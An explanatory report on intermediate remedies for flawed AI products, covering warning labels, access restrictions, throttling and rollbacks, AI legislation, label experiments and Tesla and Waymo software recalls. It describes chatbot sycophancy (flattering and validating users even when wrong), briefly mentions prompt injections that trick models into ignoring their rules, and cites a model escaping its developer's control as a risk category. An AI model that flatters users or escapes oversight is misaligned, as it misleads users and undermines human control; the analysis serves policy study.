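# Intermediate remedies for flawed AI products: warning labels, restrictions, limits and rollbacks

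## What can be done short of withdrawal, and how to judge it

An intermediate remedy leaves a flawed product on the market but changes who can use it, how they can use it, or what they know about it. It falls between leaving the product alone and withdrawing it, which means ending all access for good or until further notice. Makers and regulators of medicines and cars have used such remedies for decades. AI companies began using them in earnest after chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022, when faults began to appear in products that millions of people already used.

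Most AI products run on the company's own computers, so the company can change them for every user at once, while a car maker may need owners to bring their cars to a workshop. But this arrangement also makes the remedies hard to judge from outside, because usually only the company knows exactly what it changed and how much people used the product before and after.

### Five remedies

There are five main kinds of intermediate remedy, and companies often combine them.

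| Remedy | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Tells users of a risk, in text or a symbol, and leaves the product's behaviour unchanged | A chocolate bar whose wrapper warns of traces of nuts |
| Audience restriction | Bars a class of users, for example by age, nationality or payment | A shop that asks for proof of age before selling alcohol |
| Feature gating | Switches off or blocks one function, subject or type of request while the rest stays available | A hotel that closes its pool and goes on letting rooms |
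| Throttling | Limits how much, how long or how widely people can use the product | A pharmacy that sells each customer no more than two packs of painkillers |
| Staged rollback | Returns in steps to an earlier version, or removes or restores access in steps | A railway that goes back to last year's timetable one line at a time |

A warning label is usually the mildest of these, because it works only if people read it and act on it. The other four have no fixed order of severity. A cap of a thousand messages a day affects almost nobody, while a cap of five is close to withdrawal. An age limit fully withdraws the product from the children it catches but doesn't affect adults. Staged rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had such a version in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong).

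Any remedy that blocks something will also block some things it should not, as when a filter refuses a harmless question or an age check turns away an adult. These false positives are a drawback in themselves, and they also give honest users a reason to look for ways around the restriction.

### The developer's toolkit

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model is in use. In *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they proposed a set of tools and a procedure for using them, adapted from how security teams respond to computer break-ins. They addressed catastrophic risk from the most capable models, on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the political order.

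The reasons for expecting trouble after release also apply to smaller harms. Testers cannot try every use of a general-purpose model, and some harms take time to develop. A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to other software or find better ways of prompting it, or when the company ships a series of small updates without assessing each one.

The toolkit has five groups of measures. User-based restrictions, a form of audience restriction, either block particular people and groups or allow only those on an approved list. With access frequency limits, or throttling, the developer caps the number of prompts in a given time, the number of end users, the number of applications customers may build on the model, or the number of calls the model can make to other programs.

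Two further groups amount to feature gating. Capability restrictions can include filtering dangerous outputs, limiting how much text the model can consider at once, resetting a session after a certain number of exchanges, or stopping customers from fine-tuning the model (retraining it for a special purpose). Use-case restrictions include banning high-stakes applications and limiting the model's access to tools such as a web browser. The last group, shutdown, ranges from taking the model off the market to physically destroying the systems that hold it.

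The list omits warning labels, and rollback comes up only in passing, as something that may or may not fix the fault. Omitting labels makes sense given the subject, since a notice will not stop somebody who is trying to build a weapon. A label might help with harms that users suffer by accident, such as trusting a false answer.

O'Brien and colleagues use two invented incidents to illustrate the choice between tools. In one, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. Users discover that automated agents, which used to stall within minutes, now run without a break, and an opposition group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services. It then identifies the attackers, adds further restrictions and tracking, and lifts the cap several months later.

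In the other incident, the company withdraws the model. Attackers are using a leaked rival model to write prompt injections, text that tricks a model into ignoring its rules, faster than the company can repair its filters. The company considers limiting access to approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Restricting access works only if the company can keep everyone else out, and here it could not have done so. Both incidents are fictional, so they show how a developer might reason but are not evidence that the measures work.

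Shutting down a flawed model can itself cause harm. It breaks the applications that customers have built on the model, which could lead to deaths in some industries, and it sends business to competitors who may be less careful. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more customers come to depend on it. They point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Smaller measures make it easier to act early and as a precaution. This is a good argument, but a company with a range of options can also choose the cheapest one and do nothing more.

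These remedies all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Developers have that control when users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, but lose it if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. A downloaded copy runs on somebody else's machine, where the developer cannot impose caps, filters or rollbacks, and O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. They therefore advise developers to keep control of access, to take care with partners who hold copies of the weights, and to make sure customers' contracts allow them to impose restrictions.

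Even a developer that controls access to its model may not know who is using it. It can identify paying customers fairly easily, but people who use another company's application built on the model are much harder to tell apart, and restricting them requires identity checks and data-sharing between the two companies.

### Effect, speed and gaming

A good remedy prevents much of the harm, takes effect quickly, and is hard to game. The effect on harm is the most difficult of these to measure, and the obvious method, counting incidents before and after the remedy, can mislead badly.

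Suppose that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines, and that its owner responds by capping free use. The figures below are invented.

| | Conversations a week | Dangerous answers | Dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before the cap | 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Chatbot after the cap | 400,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Rival chatbot, extra use after the cap | 500,000 | 300 | 6 |

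The owner can truthfully announce that dangerous answers have fallen by 60%, but they fell only because people used the product less. Each conversation is as risky as before. The throttle may still have succeeded, since it works by cutting use, but that depends on where the missing 600,000 conversations went. In this example, 500,000 of them moved to a rival with a slightly worse record, where they produced 300 dangerous answers. The total across both products is 500, the same as before the throttle. This is displacement, in which harm moves to another product or channel after a remedy takes effect, and the owner's own data would not show it.

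The count can also make an effective filter look useless. If a new filter halves the rate from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000 conversations while the product's growing popularity doubles use to two million conversations, the count stays at 500.

Judging a remedy fairly requires the number of harmful events, a measure of how much the product was used, and some idea of whether the harm moved elsewhere. The company has the usage figures but may not want to publish them, and often nobody has figures on displaced harm. Counts of harmful events are also uncertain when they rely on complaints, because publicity prompts more people to complain. Companies can make a better comparison by first applying the remedy to a randomly chosen share of users and comparing them with everyone else over the same week. Changes in popularity and press coverage then affect both groups alike, although the comparison would still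 miss harm that moved elsewhere.

The speed of a remedy depends on three periods: the time to decide, from discovering the harm to choosing a remedy; the time to deploy, from that choice until the change goes live; and the time to reach every user, from then until the last affected copy has the change. Reaching every user can take minutes for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but months for software that owners must install on a car or a phone. For installed software, regulators track the completion rate, which is the share of affected products that have received the remedy. This rate measures only delivery, so it can reach 99% even if the remedy does nothing.

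Much of the procedure in *Deployment corrections* aims to shorten the time to decide. The developer decides in advance what will trigger a restriction and who has the authority to impose it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that unfold too fast for people to follow, and manual ones where the monitoring may miss something or the decision needs thought. Measured response time also depends on the starting point, so a company that counts from the first news report will appear faster than one that counts from the first complaint. In the paper's first hypothetical incident, the company learns of the misuse from journalists some time after it began.

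Both users and companies can game a remedy. Users evade it by, for example, giving a false age, entering through another app or rewording a blocked request. Companies practise token compliance when they adopt a remedy that looks like action but changes little, such as a warning deep in the terms of use or a cap set above what anyone needs. An outsider can detect evasion by trying it. Detecting token compliance requires comparing the product's behaviour before and after the announcement, and the older version is often gone by the time anyone thinks to check.

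### What the law allows

European law explicitly gives regulators options between inaction and withdrawal. Under Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules must immediately bring it into conformity, disable it, withdraw it or recall it, as appropriate. The Act's duties on providers of high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply in early December 2026. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that a risky system does not comply must order corrective action within at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots, take measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.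 None of the three articles ranks these options or mentions throttling or labels, so the choice of remedy falls to the provider and the authority.

American vehicle law also allows a product to stay in use while it is fixed, though it calls the process a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it, notify owners and repair it free of charge. This counts as a recall even when the repair is an over-the-air software update, as it was for Tesla's Autopilot in 2023. A company might otherwise release such an update quietly, but a recall comes with a public description of the defect, a count of affected vehicles and a regulator who can ask whether the fix worked.

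In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would let the government do between approving a model and blocking it.

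Section 8 of the July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the Office of Rep. Trahan published it, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction could cover all or part of the model's use. It could apply to particular categories of people, purposes, or channels of access, which together cover audience restriction and most feature gating. It could also depend on circumstances, so that a developer might keep a function running as long as specified safeguards were in place. If a corrective action would remove the danger, the order would have to describe it, but the Secretary would not have to wait for the developer to try it first.

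The bill also addresses speed and evasion. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after having good reason to believe one had occurred, and an order would take effect as soon as the government served it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover any model made by retraining the restricted one, so a company could not avoid it by adjusting the model slightly and releasing it under another name.

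The bill's powers apply only to catastrophic risks, which it defines as the prospect of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition would exclude a chatbot that harms many people in separate conversations, or a feature that invents news. The powers resemble the intermediate remedies that companies have used for ordinary product faults, but they would seldom apply to those faults.

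Trahan has since made substantive changes to the bill. The July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Section 8 may also have changed.

The SAFE AI Act would also allow measures between approval and a block, but they concern how a company develops its next model more than how it repairs one already in use. Hashim and colleagues quote provisions that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. For a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline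 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", which sounds closer to suspension than to adjustment. The emergency power would start almost at once, and most of the rest only after 18 months.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues mention approval and blocking in their account of the Act, but no intermediate measures.

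A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced the bill in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. The duty to build these controls matters as much as the power to order their use, because a developer without a way to slow its system could only shut it down.

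A regulator with any of these powers would still need to find out whether its order had worked, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give it little information for doing so. A developer's incident report would give the date, the reason the incident counts as critical and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. Its public report on each new model would cover matters such as intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Neither list includes how many people use the model or how often. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could add usage figures to the incident reports by regulation. Without them, the government would have only the same before-and-after count that was misleading in the chatbot example.

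## Warning labels on chatbots

Warning labels are the easiest intermediate remedy for outsiders to evaluate. A label doesn't change how the product behaves, so researchers can set up their own chat window, show the label to only some people, and compare the two groups without data from the company. Since 2024, several teams have done this for chatbots that flatter their users and for chatbots that state falsehoods. Labels worked somewhat better against falsehoods than against flattery, although the most encouraging result comes from a study of only 18 people.

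### A label against flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 2,610 people who had each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick the most flattering analysis later. Each participant had been through a dispute similar to one of four the researchers described, such as excluding somebody or making somebody uncomfortable. They discussed it over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

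The chatbot was equally sycophantic towards everyone, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and another saw a plain notice that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a sycophancy warning, which said the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw a harm warning, which repeated this and added that such behaviour had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

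Participants then rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

The results are in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. This makes it possible to compare questions that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The largest effect in this experiment was 0.18, on trust. At that size, a random person from the labelled group would be less trusting than a random person from the unlabelled group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

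| Compared with no banner (Cohen's d) | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No reliable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No reliable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
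| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. All the intervals in the last two rows include zero. People who read the longer warnings had a slightly lower opinion of the chatbot, but their views of their own conduct and what they intended to do about it did not reliably change.

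The paper's title claims slightly more than these numbers support. The team had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that it would call a label ineffective only if the interval ruled out a benefit of that size. The AI notice and the harm warning meet this test for willingness to repair the conflict. For people's belief that they had been right, the intervals for the two longer warnings include benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. The estimates, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the −0.11 for objectivity, which was significant. Any effect on how people judge themselves is probably small, but the experiment doesn't show that it is zero.

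The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattery, so it cannot show how much influence there was for a label to undo. Earlier experiments, some by members of the same team, had found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict. Participants had one short conversation and were immediately asked about their intentions, but nobody checked whether they apologised.

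Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons a label might change opinions of the chatbot without changing its influence. Labels may affect how people deliberately assess the system, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Users may also think a general warning does not apply to them, since people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Finally, a label may give users a false sense that they understand how the system works, which makes them more willing to rely on it.

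Only the explanation about feelings has some support from the experiment, because the banners didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for. Which explanation is correct matters for design. A more personal wording might work if people think the warning is about others, but no wording is likely to help much if flattery bypasses deliberate thought.

### Labels against false statements

Warnings should work better against false statements, since a suspicious user can look them up. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were true, slightly false or badly false, with or without a general warning that the content might be inaccurate. This inexpensive remedy made people better at spotting the false answers and did not significantly affect their belief in the true ones.

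*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) found no evidence that the standard ChatGPT warning made medical students less likely to follow its advice. In the trial, 186 students chose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases, then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. Students rarely took the advice even without a warning, so the warning could not have reduced switching by much. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of switching. Since both diagnoses were defensible, the trial cannot show whether the warning protected anyone from a mistake.

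Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025) report the result most favourable to labels in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*. They built a quiz of 18 multiple-choice questions from an American history textbook and prepared a chatbot answer to each. Six answers were accurate, six contained subtle errors or biased wording, and six were plainly wrong. One group of participants saw no warning, another saw the standard line, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", and a third saw warnings that described the particular problem in the answer on screen. When the chatbot's answer was plainly wrong, participants chose correctly 81% of the time with tailored warnings, 69% with the standard warning and 56% with none. When it was subtly flawed, the figures were 89%, 81% and 64%.

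The study had 18 participants. The percentages fit groups of six, which would mean 36 answers per group at each level of error. That would make 29 answers correct with the tailored warning, 25 with the standard one and 20 with none, so the advantage of tailoring is four answers. Even if the answers were independent, the plausible range for that advantage would be about −9 to +31 percentage points, and they aren't independent because each person gave six of them. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006), but their test compares all three groups together and doesn't show that tailored warnings beat standard ones. They call it a pilot study, and it is best read as a reason to run a larger one.

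The team had also prepared the false answers itself, so it knew where the errors were. A company would need software to find them, and that software would miss some errors and flag some true statements. One participant asked why a system able to warn about an error didn't just give the right answer. This is a serious objection to tailored warnings in general, because a company that can reliably detect a particular error can usually correct it or block the answer. A warning therefore makes most sense when the company has reason to suspect an error but cannot be sure.

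### Does a specific label work better?

In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) judge the evidence for general warnings to be the weakest and most mixed among the measures they examined. They consider more targeted cues promising, but few studies have tested them. In one of the better examples, a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people find its errors on three kinds of task.

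In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was often deliberately wrong, and answered again. Some saw a fixed disclaimer under every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. Others saw the words the model had been least sure of choosing in red or pink. Another group got an argument that pointed towards an answer without stating it.

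The aim was appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and ignoring bad advice. On the logic questions, only the fixed, general disclaimer reliably improved it. The more specific highlighting helped people resist bad advice but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice. No measure improved appropriate reliance on the jar task, and none reliably made people's final answers more accurate on either task.

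A likely reason is that the highlighting marked uncertainty about wording rather than factual errors. A model can split its probability between "large" and "big" in a true sentence, and it can assign high probability to every word of a false one. To be useful, a specific label has to track errors.

In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw a factuality indicator, such as a high or low confidence label, a percentage, or icons for the sources. Four of the six researchers had worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

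Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and answers marked as low confidence scored 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also scored 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator affected perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did. Both effects were very small (d of about 0.16). The indicator had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so a high confidence label made false answers more believable.

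Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot. This is weak evidence against indicators, because ordinary users are seldom told whether an answer is right. How people understood the indicators seems more worrying. In eight interviews that Warren and colleagues held before the experiment, some people thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again.

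Evidence that people can inspect may work better than a rating. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an online experiment with 560 people, participants found false content less convincing when search results appeared beside the chatbot's answer. Blanchard and colleagues report something similar for source citations. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations from the chatbot increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

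Blanchard and colleagues also separate three things a warning might change: whether users are sceptical, whether they check the answer, and whether they rely on it. A general label acts mainly on scepticism. It can help when checking is easy or when people are asked to judge accuracy, as in the study by Nahar and colleagues. It helps much less when a user wants to know who was to blame for a quarrel, because no search result will settle that.

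### Repetition and reassurance

People who see the same warning repeatedly may stop noticing it, an effect called habituation. Bo and colleagues discuss a form of it called alarm fatigue, in which users learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. A permanent banner encourages this. If a chatbot makes a serious error in one answer out of twenty, the banner is irrelevant to the other nineteen, and a user who ignores it will usually come to no harm. Bo and colleagues expect fixed disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users. They suggest varying the warnings within the conversation, or showing them only where errors are common.

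The experiments were so short that we can learn almost nothing from them about how well labels work over time. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues took a median of under ten minutes, and those in the Warren experiment averaged six and a half minutes. None of the studies followed people through weeks of ordinary use. Where a label did help, the effect was measured in people seeing it for the first time in that setting, and the effect may well be smaller for someone who opens the same app every day.

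Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers can raise confidence, because readers take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. Each of 52 participants read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. The texts had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. Average trust across 378 sets of ratings was high, at 3.94 out of 5. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them.

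The evidence that disclaimers increase confidence in AI is thin. It comes from written comments, including one from a participant who said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The ratings don't show that people trusted AI texts more when they carried a disclaimer. The measure of influence is also doubtful, since people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.26 for a banner. The idea remains plausible, and Zhu and colleagues found weak evidence for it. Their tailored-warning group trusted the system more than the other groups did, but each group had only six people.

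### What the laws require

California requires warning labels on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved that October, the operator must say clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. In a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

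The disclosure closely resembles the plain AI notice that had no detectable effect in the sycophancy experiment. The law is meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, which the experiment didn't test. But the result suggests that the disclosure won't also protect users from flattery.

None of these experiments tested a break reminder. An eight-turn chat ends long before the third hour, and a reminder may work by interrupting people rather than informing them. The experiments on chatbot labels also studied adults, most of them recruited online, while the law's strictest duties concern children.

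Many children may never see the warning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, says that users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, spend an average of around two hours a day on it. An average user would therefore not reach the three-hour mark, when the warning appears, even in a single unbroken session. Heavier users would see it only if the operator knows they are minors, and the law does not require the operator to find out.

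Ibrahim and colleagues cite a New York bill, S9051B, alongside SB 243 as an example of lawmakers' interest in warnings, but the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 relies mainly on feature gating. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and building emotional dependency among them, and puts the civil penalty at up to $25,000. Companies must also check users' ages by more than one method, and at least one method must not depend on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

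The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no results yet. It targets the behaviour itself, which the sycophancy experiment suggests is the right approach. It will also be harder to enforce than a banner requirement, which anyone can check by looking at the screen. Deciding whether a chatbot has built up a child's emotional dependency takes judgement and probably access to the conversations.

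California has since gone beyond labels too. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported in September that Governor Newsom had signed bills that limit children's chatbot sessions. The bills also require developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

### Complying without changing the product

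Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot as sycophantic as the one in the experiment. To meet the disclosure duties in SB 243, it could put an AI notice above the chat, add a line about suitability for minors and set a three-hour timer for users who have given an age under 18. One update could make these changes for every user. The company would then have complied with those duties, even though the chatbot would still tell people they were right.

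Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable person test. The law firm suggests that companies may want to post the notice even if they think most users already know they are talking to a machine, because of the risk of civil claims. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, which is far more than it costs to display a notice.

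Other parts of SB 243 regulate the chatbot itself. Operators must have a protocol to stop it from producing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to a crisis service. For known minors, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The July draft went further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. It would also have required regular outside audits and an AI notice for every user at the start of a conversation and again every three hours. The final law has none of these requirements. The legislature kept the labels but dropped the rule on engagement, which was the part of the bill closest to addressing sycophancy.

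A label may protect the company less than it hopes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The decision didn't depend on a disclaimer, but it suggests that a company cannot easily make customers responsible for checking what its chatbot tells them.

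The reporting rules in California's law will make it hard to tell whether the law works. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The July draft would have required operators to report how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, which would have come closer to measuring harm. The final text limits each report to the referral count and descriptions of the company's protocols, so the state won't have the usage figures it needs to interpret the count.

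## Software recalls of Tesla Autopilot and Waymo robotaxis

Federal regulators publish far more information about faulty cars than California will receive about companion chatbots. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a further investigation, called a recall query, if it doubts that a recall has fixed a defect.

NHTSA has opened recall queries into two recalls of AI driving software. Tesla recalled Autopilot, which assists a human driver, in December 2023. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled the software of its driverless taxis in December 2025 because the taxis were passing stopped school buses. Both companies updated nearly every vehicle, but the same kinds of crashes and violations continued.

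### The defect in Autopilot

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Drivers find it hard to stay alert when the car does most of the driving well, and a driver who has stopped watching may not be able to take over in time.

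Before the recall, NHTSA studied 956 crashes from reports up to 30 August 2023 and gave the results in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation. The agency set aside 489 crashes, for example because Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

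NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design, which made drivers confident because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but did too little to check that they were still paying attention. Tesla conceded in its recall filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall therefore treated misuse by drivers as a defect in the car, which makes sense if the maker could have foreseen it.

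Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. This was eight weeks after NHTSA began a series of meetings with the company about the agency's concerns, on 16 October, and 18 months after NHTSA stepped up its investigation, in June 2022.

### Five changes to the software

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
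|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise which features are on | An optional setting that starts both features with a single pull of the control, and cancels both if the driver overrides the steering |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights, on those roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the moments after it starts |
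| Drivers stop paying attention later in the journey | A one-week suspension from Autopilot for repeated inattention |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the centre screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

With the older controls, a driver who turned the wheel could cancel Autosteer while cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so the driver might not notice that it had stopped steering. With the new single-pull setting on, turning the wheel cancels both, and the car slows enough to alert the driver.

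The larger alerts are similar to a warning label, and people may get used to them in the same way. The suspension is a short audience restriction that applies only to drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, so it does not affect careful drivers. It also takes a lot of inattention to trigger. A driver can get a strike when an alert escalates or when warnings become frequent. Three strikes lead to a forced disengagement, and three or five forced disengagements lead to a suspension, depending on whether a cabin camera is available to watch the driver. A driver could therefore collect nine or 15 strikes before losing Autopilot for a week.

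Tesla made the attention checks stricter on some stretches of the roads Autopilot was not designed for, but left Autopilot available on those roads rather than using feature gating to block it. The remedy addressed the mismatch between driver checks and automation mainly by strengthening the checks. It did little to change how much of the driving the car did or how easily a driver could hand it over.

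### A completion rate of 99%

Tesla delivered the update over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 vehicles (89.7%) had received it by Tesla's first report, on 1 May 2024. The share rose to 97.6% by October 2024 and 98.8% (2,007,492 vehicles) by January 2026. Recalls that require a workshop visit usually reach a much smaller share of vehicles.

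Other Tesla recalls have had equally high completion rates, so Tesla is evidently good at delivering software, regardless of what the software does. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026), a recall for software that might not detect an unlatched bonnet had reached 1,836,632 of 1,849,638 vehicles by July 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V153* (2026) lists 6,510 of 6,557 vehicles for a recall over a muted pedestrian warning sound. Both rates are 99.3%.

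The completion rate is flawed even as a measure of delivery. NHTSA also counts a vehicle as remedied if an inspection found that it didn't need the remedy. Tesla reported that none of its two million Autopilot vehicles had been scrapped, stolen or exported. This is hard to believe of a fleet that includes cars from 2012, so some of the 23,728 vehicles still without the update have probably left American roads.

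More importantly, a car counts as remedied once it has the new software, even if its owner has never switched on the single-pull setting.

### What 20 crashes can show

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened recall query RQ24009. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons for the query, which included 20 crashes in updated cars and the results of early tests. It records no injuries or deaths in those crashes.

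| Type of crash | Original investigation | Updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

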